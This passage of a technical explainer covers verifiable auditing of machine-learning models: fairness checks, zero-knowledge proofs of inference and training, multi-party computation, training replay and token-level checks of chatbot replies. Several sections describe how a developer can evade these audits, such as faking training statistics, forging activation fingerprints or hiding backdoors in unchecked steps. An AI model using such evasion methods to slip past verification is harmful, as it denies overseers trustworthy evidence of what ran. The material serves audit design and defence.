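Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also calculate how often the check would expose altered answers. They treat every possible set of answers to n cases as a point in n-dimensional space. The sets that are accurate enough form a ball of radius τ around the correct answers, and the fair sets form a flat surface that cuts through the ball at distance δ from its centre. They assume that the honest answers are equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball and that the developer changes them as little as possible to reach the flat surface. The auditor detects the change if the altered answers lie outside the ball.

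The formula in the paper has a sign error. With ten cases and δ equal to half of τ, it gives a probability of 1.27, which is impossible. The paper's own geometric argument leads to

$$P = \frac{\int_{\alpha}^{\pi/2}\sin^n\theta\,d\theta-\cos\alpha\,\sin^{n-1}\alpha}{\int_0^{\pi/2}\sin^n\theta\,d\theta}$$

where α is the angle whose cosine is δ/τ. The corrected formula gives about 0.56 for the same example. A lower bound that the paper derives from the formula has the same error and is unreliable.

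| Labelled cases | Detection when δ/τ = 0.1 | Detection when δ/τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 56% |
| 100 | 20% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 98% | Over 99% |

If the correct answers have no gap (δ = 0), the chance of detection is zero for any number of cases. Otherwise, the table suggests that about 1,000 labels make detection almost certain.

That conclusion is too optimistic because of the assumption about honest answers. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, more than 99.9% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius. The calculation therefore places almost every honest model right at the error threshold, where even small changes push its answers outside the ball. A real model may be well below the threshold, so its answers could change much more without leaving the ball. The formula also treats answers as continuous quantities, although a loan decision is either yes or no. These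 probabilities therefore can't be taken as the detection rate of a real audit.

### Results on photographs and census data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the check on two standard datasets. The first, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as whether the person is smiling. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict these attributes and measured the parity gap between men and women. The second, ACSEmployment, contains US census data for predicting whether a person has a job. They used the 2018 data for Minnesota, trained a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression (a simple linear method), and compared people recorded only as white with everyone else.

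They then altered the models' answers in several ways and measured how large a parity gap the altered answers could hide. Before they applied an error threshold, the answers could hide 10 to 20 points, nearly the whole gap in most cases. The honest models' error ranged from about 10% to 20%, so no single threshold would have suited every task.

For the main test, they set τ from the best accuracy on each task and tried audit budgets from 100 to 5,000 labelled cases.

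| Task | Hidden gap as the budget grew |
|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | Fell to zero |
| CelebA, another attribute | Stayed above zero |
| ACSEmployment, boosted trees | Stayed above zero |
| ACSEmployment, logistic regression | Stayed above zero |

Smiling is easy to recognise, so the models had similar accuracy and the threshold was tight. On the harder tasks, a model could make extra errors without looking unusual. More labels reduce random measurement error, but not the gap between an honest model's error and the threshold. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that a larger budget cannot always stop a developer from hiding unfairness.

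Loan repayment is probably more like the harder tasks, because even a careful lender cannot predict who will lose a job. A regulator could still use the check to limit how large a gap a lender can hide, but would have to repeat the experiment on loan data to estimate that limit.

### Comparing two sources

An auditor can also compare the model's answers with decisions that real users received. Godinot describes audits that use predictions collected earlier by scraping (automatically recording what a public service displays). Unlike the accuracy check, this comparison doesn't require labels, so it works equally well when the task is hard or the correct answers have no gap.

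For the lender, the auditor could ask applicants for copies of their decision letters, then submit the same applications through the audit interface. If the answers differ in a share d of cases, the chance of finding at least one difference among k comparisons is

$$1-(1-d)^k$$

Hiding the 13-point gap in the earlier example required changing at least 5.2% of the answers. At that rate, an auditor who makes 57 randomly chosen comparisons has a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. If only 1% of answers differ, the same chance requires 299 comparisons.

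Comparing decisions for the same people is much more sensitive than comparing two separate estimates of the gap. If each estimate uses 2,135 people per group, each has a margin of error of 3 percentage points in the worst case, and the difference between them has a margin of about 4.2 points. The auditor could miss a four-point discrepancy after querying the model about thousands of people, but comparing its decisions for the same few hundred people would probably show that some had changed.

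A single mismatch does not prove dishonesty. The lender may have updated its model between the two decisions, the applicant's income may have changed, or someone may have miscopied a number. If such causes produce mismatches in 1% of cases, an auditor who makes 57 comparisons has a 44% chance of finding at least one. With 300 comparisons, the auditor would expect about three innocent mismatches, plus about 16 more if the lender had altered 5.2% of its answers. The auditor should record the date and model version for both sources, so that a genuine update doesn't count against the lender.

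The two sources have to be independent. A file of past decisions from the lender adds little, because the lender could alter it to match its answers. Letters from applicants are better evidence if the auditor collects enough from both groups. However, applicants who volunteer their letters may differ from the rest, and the comparison would miss alterations that affect only people who did not volunteer.

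Privacy is often the main obstacle. Godinot considers data from users the easiest source in principle, but notes that auditors usually query or scrape the model instead, for privacy and computational reasons. A loan application contains sensitive financial details, and a lender's decisions are not public, so an auditor cannot scrape them. The method is easier to apply to results that a service shows openly, such as a shop's prices or a search engine's rankings. The auditor may have no second source for an internal fraud score that customers never see.

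## Proving a property of a model that stays hidden

A lender can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its approval gap is below ten points without revealing its model. The proof lets an auditor verify that the lender carried out a computation correctly, and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. The lender can no longer alter individual answers, because it has to show that one fixed model produced them all. Keeping the model hidden avoids much of the dispute over how much a developer should disclose. However, the proof applies to a rounded version of the model and takes far longer to produce than the model takes to run.

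### The steps of the audit

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model, a short value computed from the weights and a secret random number. Nobody can recover the weights from this value, and the lender cannot find other weights that match it. If the check concerns training, the lender also commits to the training data.
2. The auditor supplies the applications, and the two sides write the check as additions and multiplications of whole numbers.
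3. The lender runs the check on its hidden model and produces the proof.
4. The auditor verifies the proof against the commitment.

The lender has to commit to its model before it sees the applications. Otherwise it could build a model that treats the groups alike only on those applications.

Suppose the auditor sends 600 applications from group A and 400 from group B, and the model approves a of the first and b of the second. The rule is a/600 − b/400 ≤ 0.10. Division is awkward inside a proof, so the two sides multiply everything by 1,200:

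$$2a - 3b \le 120$$

If a model approves 390 applicants from group A and 208 from group B, 2a − 3b is 156, which is over the limit of 120, so the lender cannot prove compliance. A model that approves 380 and 220 passes with 100. A second condition, 3b − 2a ≤ 120, rules out a model that favours group B. The proof also has to show that the committed model made each of the 1,000 decisions, so it must cover all of the model's arithmetic, which is nearly all of the work.

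Even comparing two numbers is tricky, because proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) expresses "c is the larger of a and b" in two parts. The equation (c − a)(c − b) = 0 forces c to equal one of the two numbers. A lookup table of permitted values then ensures that neither c − a nor c − b is negative. For functions such as exponentials, a lookup table lists each possible input with its output.

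### How rounding changes the model

A model's weights are decimals, so the developer multiplies them by a scale factor and rounds. With a scale factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.12345 becomes 123. Rounding a single weight does little harm, but rounding at the wrong point in a calculation can ruin the result.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues illustrate this with the softmax, a function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the loan model's exponentials are 0.5 for default and 1 for repayment. Their sum is 1.5, so the applicant's chance of repaying is 1/1.5, or about 67%. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, and the sum becomes 1,500.

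| Calculation | Chance of default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Divide 500 and 1,000 by 1,500, then round | 0 | 0.001 |
| Round the sum to 2 first, then divide 500 and 1,000 by 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Scale the exponentials again, then divide 500,000 and 1,000,000 by 1,500 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

In the second row, the results in scaled units are 0 and 1, and 1 stands for only a thousandth. In the third, both probabilities are 25% too low. (The paper gives 33%, which is the error in the sum.)

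The third method can also reverse a decision. If an applicant's true chance of repaying is 70%, the scaled exponentials are 429 and 1,000. Their sum, 1.429 in ordinary units, rounds to 1, so the calculated chance of repaying becomes 100%. A lender with a cut-off of 80% would then approve an applicant it should have rejected. With the last method, rounding at this step changes the decision only for applicants very close to the cut-off, such as one at 79.96%, whose score rounds up to 80%.

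The loss affects users only if the lender deploys the rounded model. But if the lender keeps using the original, the proof is about a model that isn't used to decide applications.

### What ZKAudit lost and what it cost

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built an early system, ZKAudit, that can prove how a developer trained a model as well as what the model does. The developer commits to the training data, proves each step of training, and then commits to the final weights. Public random numbers set the order of the training examples, so the developer cannot choose an order that skews the result. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on the same data and weights.

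They compared training in rounded arithmetic with ordinary training on three sets of images.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with ZKAudit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 39.0% | 38.5% | 0.5 points |
| Flowers | 80.4% | 79.7% | 0.7 points |
| Cars | 50.4% | 49.8% | 0.6 points |

A film recommender lost nothing measurable. These small losses depended on rounding to the nearest whole number. An earlier method always rounded down, so 7/4 became 1 instead of 2. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, rounding down cut accuracy from 70.4% to 59.1% for the smallest of three models and from 88.8% to 79.2% for the most accurate. (An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five.)

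Developers can recover lost accuracy by using more computing time. An eightfold increase in the scale factor raised the time to prove one training step on one image from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, mainly because the lookup tables grew. Verification took about 10 milliseconds either way. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that proving a whole training run could cost as little as $282, with accuracy within 1% of ordinary training. They trained the models in full but did not produce every proof.

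Individual audits varied far more in cost:

| Audit | Work involved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a recommender ranks an item unusually low, to within 5 points | 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Copyright or demographic check of training images | 1,020 flower images | $108 |
| How recommendations would change under different inputs or settings | Two proved training runs | $8,456 |

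The sample sizes in the first two rows correspond to 90% confidence. The first three prices appear to leave out the proof of training, which makes the last audit look relatively expensive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is only 0.07% of the average cost of auditing the accounts of an S&P 500 company. But the recommender was a small model trained on 900,188 film ratings, so its audit price is a poor guide to the cost of auditing the systems such a company would run.

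### A fairness proof in under a minute

Proofs are already fast for a model like the lender's. In *AudiFair*, Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tested a fairness audit on boosted trees, a common choice for tables of financial data. With 10,000 samples, 10 features and 100 trees of depth 3, the proof took 42 seconds to produce and 2 seconds to verify.

Such a model does little arithmetic. Each application passes through at most three comparisons per tree, or 300 in all, so the audit involves about 3 million comparisons. Rounding should also do little harm, since a test of whether income is above $40,000 gives the same result when incomes are whole dollars. But the model adds up the trees' values at the end, and those still need rounding.

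AudiFair also addresses the choice of test data, by combining commitments and proofs with coin tossing, a way for two parties who distrust each other to agree on random numbers. In a typical version, each side commits to a secret number, both reveal them, and the sum determines the outcome. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. These random numbers can determine the test data, which prevents the lender from picking easy cases and the auditor from picking misleading ones.

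The proof does not remove sampling error, so a lender near the limit needs the same safety margin as in an ordinary audit. More samples would narrow that margin but would probably make the proof take longer.

### The largest language model proved so far

As of November 2026, the largest language model with published proving times appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. A larger case may exist, since *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of DeepSeek. Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare proved Maverick's inference with a research prototype called FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on one H100 graphics processor with 24 CPU cores.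 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so the proof is much smaller than the model's full size suggests.

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds, although the two systems may have used different hardware.

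Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system that proves smaller models but longer texts.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second | 92.5 seconds in total, or 44 tokens a second |
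| Proving time compared with running the model | About 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Positions where the top choice of token changes | 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text | 13.7% |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads are not directly comparable, because each is relative to a different way of running the model. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

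Both systems replace the original model with one that uses only whole numbers. If this changes the top token, the result is not necessarily an error, because two words may fit equally well. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's version scored within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers ran no such tests, so nobody has published how much worse the provable Maverick is at tasks. FlashProve's developers also started from a version with weights compressed to four bits, which probably explains part of the difference from the original.

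Many companies would want to keep serving the original model, whose replies may not match the proofs. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports a test in which none of 192 replies generated in ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A looser check accepts some deviations but gives weaker evidence that the right model wrote the reply. FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one token per request, although checking every token made no measurable difference to speed.

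Proofs of training are further behind for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Those times cover a challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of the text in a training run, and committing to the weights adds around two minutes per billion parameters. In four models of between one and two billion parameters, the softmax took 56–64% of the proving time.

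### One proof offline or a proof for every answer

A fairness audit needs one proof, which the lender can produce overnight on a separate computer. Whether the proof takes 42 seconds or a whole day, it doesn't delay any applicant's decision. The service slows down only if the developer must attach a proof to every answer before sending it. *zkComposer* (2026) warns that this delay "severely degrades user experience".

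FlashProve shows how long the delay would be for a chatbot. It processes requests in batches of 24, according to Solberg. At 110 tokens a second, a full batch of 1,024-token requests takes almost four minutes, even though the average is nine seconds per request. The user would then spend another 17 seconds verifying a 19 MB proof on a 24-thread processor.

The developer can send the answer at once and the proof later, so the user doesn't have to wait, but the proof takes just as much computation. Anthropic's measurements imply that a developer would need 70 to 95 times as many processors for proofs as for reading the same text. Proving one request in 1,000, chosen at random after the developer has committed to its replies, would add only 7–10% to the processors needed for reading. An auditor would then catch widespread substitution of a cheaper model but probably miss a few altered replies.

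*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random parts of each computation in the background, so that the company can serve its ordinary model unchanged. By default, the test tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, so it can catch a company that answers with a smaller model, but not one that swaps models for 40% of the tokens. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. So far, Song's complete proofs cover a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and take 450 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which also proves only a sample of a model's layers, reports a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters.

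Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, conclude that full proofs are the right tool for audits on demand. For a continuous stream of answers, sampling, secure hardware and re-running the computation all take less computing. Their conclusion fits large models better than small ones. If AudiFair's proving time is roughly proportional to the number of applications, a lender with 2,000 applicants a day could prove each day's decisions in under ten seconds.

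### Audits shared among several parties

Zero-knowledge proofs work best when one company holds all the secrets. If several banks want to train a credit model together without showing each other their customers' records, they can use secure multi-party computation, in which several computers compute a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. For example, the banks can split an applicant's income into three random-looking numbers that add up to it and give one to each of three computers. The computers can add values split this way without communicating, but they have to communicate to multiply them.

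Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, built a system called Arc that audits such models after the fact. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment can ask for an audit months after the decision, and Arc ensures that everyone supplies the same data and model as before:

1. After training, the owner of the model gets a receipt with commitments to the data and the model.
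2. When the model decides an application, the applicant gets an extended receipt that also covers the application and the decision.
3. At the audit, each party enters its secret data again, and the computers check the data against the receipt.
4. If everything matches, they run the audit, for example to find which features affected the decision most. If not, Arc identifies the party whose data don't match.

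For the check, Arc treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and compares values at a random point. The list (3, 5) becomes 3z + 5z², which is 26 when z is 2. If a bank changes the list to (3, 6), the value becomes 30. Two different long lists could give the same value at a few points, but the range of possible points is so large that the chance of picking one of them is negligible. Arc also adds a random number to the result so that it reveals nothing about the data.

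Lycklama and colleagues report that Arc's consistency checks are up to 10,000 times faster than those based on older commitments, but Arc does not speed up the rest of the computation. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even an eight-layer image model this way, with protection against cheating, could require 5 petabytes of communication and $450,000 in network fees.

Arc also requires at least one computer in each joint computation to be honest. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe Arc as free of any assumption about collusion, which contradicts its threat model. If all the computers belong to banks that want to hide the same problem, the banks can pool their shares and read the secret data. A regulator could prevent this by running one of the computers.

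A later system, Priveri, applies multi-party computation to language models and hides test inputs at random positions to catch cheating. Scaramuzza and colleagues report a time of 22.1 seconds on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. How much time this saves over zkLLM, a widely used zero-knowledge system, depends on which zkLLM measurement is used. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on the same model, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens on a model of that size, excluding the one-off setup. Priveri's guarantee is weaker than zkLLM's because its check is statistical and its parties must not collude.

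### What a proof leaves open

A lender may prove that its committed model is fair and then use a different one for real applicants. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes detecting this with challenges. For example, an applicant with a rejection letter could ask for a proof that the committed model rejects that application. A few dozen random challenges would probably expose a lender whose deployed model decides 5% of cases differently. But an honest lender that runs the original model in ordinary arithmetic may also fail a challenge if rounding changes a borderline decision. To avoid this, the lender should deploy exactly the version it committed to.

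The value of a proof also depends on its test data. If every application comes from someone with a perfect repayment history, the model will approve nearly everyone in both groups, and the lender can honestly prove a gap close to zero. Coin tossing stops either side from choosing the cases, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative source of cases. AudiFair needs no data from real users, which protects privacy and allows certification before launch, but the auditor must then establish separately that the test data resemble the people who will apply.

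Proofs of training have a similar limit. The lender can prove that it trained on the records it committed to, but those records may be false. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against tampering with the data before the commitment.

Some private information can still leak. ZKAudit and FlashProve reveal the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights. The audit's result is also public, so the developer and the auditor have to agree on questions whose answers don't give away the data.

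Finally, the software may contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers used a proof assistant to check the protocol's mathematics, but Help Net Security reports that they don't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the code all agree. An auditor who relies on such a proof should have someone examine the verifier's code, because an error there could let a false claim pass.

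## Checking training and inference by records, re-running and secure hardware

An auditor can also check a computation by running it again. This takes about as much computing as the original, which for a large language model is far less than a proof takes. Re-running only a random sample takes even less. The drawback for the developer is that whoever re-runs the model normally needs its weights.

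The auditor doesn't need to sample the decisions made by the lender's boosted trees, because they can re-run a day's 2,000 decisions on a copy of the model in seconds. Sampling matters for large models, especially when checking training, where repeating the full run would double the cost.

### Sealing the records before choosing what to check

Training consists of many steps, each of which updates the weights using one batch of examples. An audit by replay works as follows:

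1. The developer and the auditor agree on the starting model, the data and the settings.
2. During training, the developer commits to a record of every step. Every few steps, it also saves a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of the training state.
3. When training ends, the developer seals the records by publishing one short value that fixes them all.
4. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random.
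5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, re-runs the training from there and compares the result with the record.

If the developer knew earlier which steps would be checked, it could do those steps honestly and cheat on the rest. Besides the weights, a checkpoint has to contain the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Without these, even an honest replay would give a different result.

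The same procedure works for a chatbot, with each answer taking the place of a training step. As with a proof of training, a match does not show that the data were sound.

### The chance of catching an altered step

Suppose a run has N steps, the developer altered k of them, and the auditor replays b. The first step the auditor draws is honest with probability (N − k)/N. If it is, the second is honest with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The auditor misses everything only if all b steps are honest, so the chance of catching at least one altered step is

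$$P = 1-\frac{N-k}{N}\cdot\frac{N-k-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-k-b+1}{N-b+1} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{b}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

If five of 100 steps were altered, replaying two steps chosen at random has a 1 − (95/100)(94/99), or 9.8%, chance of catching at least one of them. The table lists the number of replays needed for a 90% chance.

| Altered steps among 100 | Replays needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 5 | 37 |
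| 10 | 20 |
| 25 | 8 |

If the developer skips 5% of a million training steps to save money, replaying 45 steps chosen at random has a 90% chance of catching it. If it alters only five steps, the auditor has to replay about 369,000 for the same chance. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few training examples are enough to plant a backdoor, so random replay is much better at catching skipped work than sabotage. They released a language model with the records and software for replaying any step of its main training run, and hope that many volunteers will together cover the whole run.

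A single altered step counts as one wrong step, even though it affects all later weights, because the later steps are computed correctly from a wrong state. To check a randomly drawn step, the auditor replays training from the preceding checkpoint, which also re-runs the steps in between and so helps the auditor. In one calculation for a 200-step run with five altered steps and a checkpoint every five steps, ten random draws included an altered step 23% of the time, but the replays included one 55% of the time.

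### Checking suspicious steps first

Training produces figures that may reveal where something went wrong, such as the loss (a measure of prediction error) and the size of each update. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system that ranks training steps by how unusual these figures are. The system directs about 80% of its checks at the most suspicious 15% of steps and the rest at a random sample of the remaining steps.

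The test of the ranking used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The number of checks in each row gives at least a 90% chance of picking an altered step.

| Alteration | Altered steps in the top 15 | Random checks | Ranked checks | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled in 5 steps | 2 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
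| Learning rate quadrupled in 10 steps | 5 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 0 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

In the first row, the auditor uses 10 of the 12 checks on the 15 most suspicious steps, two of which are altered. The chance of missing both is (5 × 4)/(15 × 14), or 9.5%, before counting the other two checks. In the last row, the auditor checks all 15 suspicious steps, finds none altered, and still needs to check 31 others.

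These savings are hard to rely on. Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The developer also writes the figures that determine the ranking. When Xia and colleagues replaced the suspicious figures in a 200-step run with ordinary-looking ones, the ranked audit needed 92 checks and the random one 74. An auditor who wants a guarantee against a developer who knows the ranking should therefore plan for at least as many checks as random sampling needs.

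In a complete test on a model with 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and one skipped update in a 100-step training run, then drew ten steps at random to check. The auditor's program accepted the first seven and stopped at the eighth, step 35, where the developer had reported an update of size zero but re-running the step gave 0.085. Checking these eight steps meant re-running 34 steps, counting repeats, and took 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds that training took.

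### Why two identical runs can differ

In that test, the auditor could demand an exact match because both sides used the same type of processor and special settings. Ordinarily, two runs of the same program can give slightly different results even when no one cheats.

Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and the order in which it combines them depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is handling.

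These tiny differences can change a chatbot's reply. If two words have almost the same score, rounding can decide which ranks first, and every later word depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a model with 235 billion parameters. The model produced 80 different replies, even though it always took the top-scoring word.

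The developer can fix the order of every operation, which makes an exact comparison possible but slows the computation. Alternatively, the auditor can accept small differences, which requires no change to the developer's system but gives a dishonest developer some room to hide changes.

### Paying for exact results with speed

Xia and colleagues' settings slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13.4% on texts of 512 tokens and by 49.9% on texts of 2,048. For the smaller model, the slowdown ranged from 18.4% to 78.6%. Nearly all of the slowdown came from fixing the order of operations, since the commitments and checkpoints added less than 1%. The settings changed next-token accuracy on held-out text by at most 0.011 percentage points for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Replays reproduced all 2,100 tested steps exactly, but only on matching hardware and software.

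Donaghy and colleagues went further and made every operation give the same result on Nvidia and Apple graphics processors and on ordinary processors. They had to give up any feature that one of these chip types lacks. Apple's graphics processors, for example, treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the other chips must do the same. Their reproducible matrix multiplications ran several times slower than standard ones. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model also trained on fewer tokens and had weaker benchmark scores. For a developer who wants the best model for a given budget, this is a loss of performance.

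For chatbots, the usual remedy is a "batch-invariant" program, which gives the same answer however many other requests share the processor. Its measured effect on speed varies enormously:

- *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second, when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 had to use the slower program.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay on Nvidia's Hopper chips. This is the developers' own figure, for a fixed set of hardware and software.
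- *CoRun* (2026) avoids batch-invariant programs by padding the work so that the processor always handles it in the same shape. On three large models, this gave 15–324% more throughput than the batch-invariant method. The system works best when every request needs a repeatable answer.

The three results come from different systems with different baselines, so they don't establish a typical overhead. An auditor should ask for a measurement of the overhead on the developer's own service at its usual load.

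Even a "deterministic" setting does not guarantee identical results. *Vosti* (2026) tested such settings in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models, and found that next-token scores still differed when the programs changed how they batched, split or reused work. The auditor should therefore have the honest system repeat the same requests under light and heavy load before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

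### Accepting small differences

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, which checks training while tolerating rounding differences and keeping the weights secret. It divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. The developer records only the values that enter and leave each block. The client later picks blocks, and a secure processor on the developer's side re-runs them.

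Recording slowed training by 11–28% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18–36% for an 8-billion-parameter model, depending on block size. Larger blocks slow training less but take longer to check. Storage is the bigger burden. At a middle setting, training the larger model on 2,048 examples produced 206 GB of records. At that rate, 100,000 examples would produce about 10 terabytes.

Jin and colleagues calculated how often a client would catch different kinds of cheating in the 8-billion-parameter model:

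| What the developer did | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped 25% of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisoned 10% of the data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisoned 10% of the data | 10%, only where data enter the model | 97.8% |
| Changed 10% of the weights | 50% | 50.0% |

The result in the third row is weaker than it looks. Data enter through only 16 of the run's 128 blocks, so a budget of 10% of all blocks appears to cover about 13 of those 16.

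The tolerance can also be a weakness. When a chatbot's answers were checked in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the rounding differences were about as large as the smallest changes that could alter a prediction. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend checking with at least 32-bit numbers. They report that recording slowed inference by 4–15% for the two language models, but these timings seem to use their default 16-bit format. Switching to 32 bits would double the memory a service needs for its weights.

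Another system, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), sets the tolerance from experiments that ran the same training on ten types of graphics processor and measured how far honest results differed. It compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change, and looks at the whole spread of differences because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. In the paper's tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, an attack always got past a limit on overall distance when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart, but never got past OVIG.

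OVIG needs much less storage. For a million-step run that trains 24.9 million of the model's parameters, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps reduces the records from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. Su and colleagues estimate that total computing rises by 14.3% if a committee of five replays 5% of the run.

The success rate of zero applies only to the parts of the run that the committee checks. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, the run has 500 intervals, and the committee replays 25 of them. A developer who cheats in one interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Su and colleagues therefore propose that the developer pay a deposit of about $493 and lose money if a check fails. This may deter a developer who wants to save on computing, but the deposit would have to be much larger to deter one for whom a hidden backdoor is valuable.

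Honest developers can also fail the audit. Under fixed conditions, at most 0.433% of honest steps fell outside the measured range. Su and colleagues triple that range for actual audits, but a limit set on one dataset still rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on another. If each of the 25 intervals carried that risk independently, 24% of honest developers would fail. A regulator using such a test should set the limit on the data in question and re-run any failed interval on other hardware before punishing anyone.

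| | AFTune | OVIG | ReplayAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Largest language model | 14 billion parameters | 4 billion | 7 billion in a full audit, 14 billion in a replay test |
| Who re-runs the work | A secure processor on the developer's side | A committee of five | An auditor with matching hardware |
| Match required | Within a tolerance | Within a tolerance | Exact |
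| Extra time | 11–36%, before any checks | 14.3%, with 5% of the run replayed | 13–50% for 7 billion parameters, before any checks |
| False alarms | No measured rate | Up to 1.1% of honest intervals | None in 29 audits of an honest run |

### Checking a chatbot's answers token by token

An auditor can check a chatbot's reply faster than the chatbot wrote it. The chatbot has to produce one token at a time, but the auditor already has the whole text and can process it in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual speedup at three to five times.

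*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the provider sends a short fingerprint of the model's internal activations with each reply. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token reply. The auditor runs the reply through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations. In its developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using the method in a project that trained a model partly on computers the organisers did not control. The checks ran up to 100 times faster than the computation they checked.

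Karvonen and colleagues are less positive about TOPLOC. They say its single tolerance for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. A more basic problem, they say, is that the fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write any text it liked, run it through the right model and send a perfect fingerprint.

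Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks which tokens the provider's model chose. A chatbot usually picks each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, they get the same noise and should pick the same token. Suppose the auditor's totals are 2.5 for "Paris", 2.4 for "the" and 0.4 for "Lyon". If the provider's reply has "the", it is only 0.1 below the top total, which rounding could explain, but "Lyon" would be 2.1 below, which is much more suspicious. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest systems.

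More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method gave a random batch from a version of the model with 4-bit weights a higher score than a random honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. The provider does no extra computing and doesn't have to change how it runs the model. A related method that compares compressed activations needs only two tokens, but it requires the provider to send extra data and does not check the choice of words.

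Small changes are harder to detect when the two sides use different chips. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the method had difficulty detecting a slight increase in randomness because honest results from two types of Nvidia processor already differed. The auditor also needs a copy of the weights, so the method only suits open models or auditors the developer trusts.

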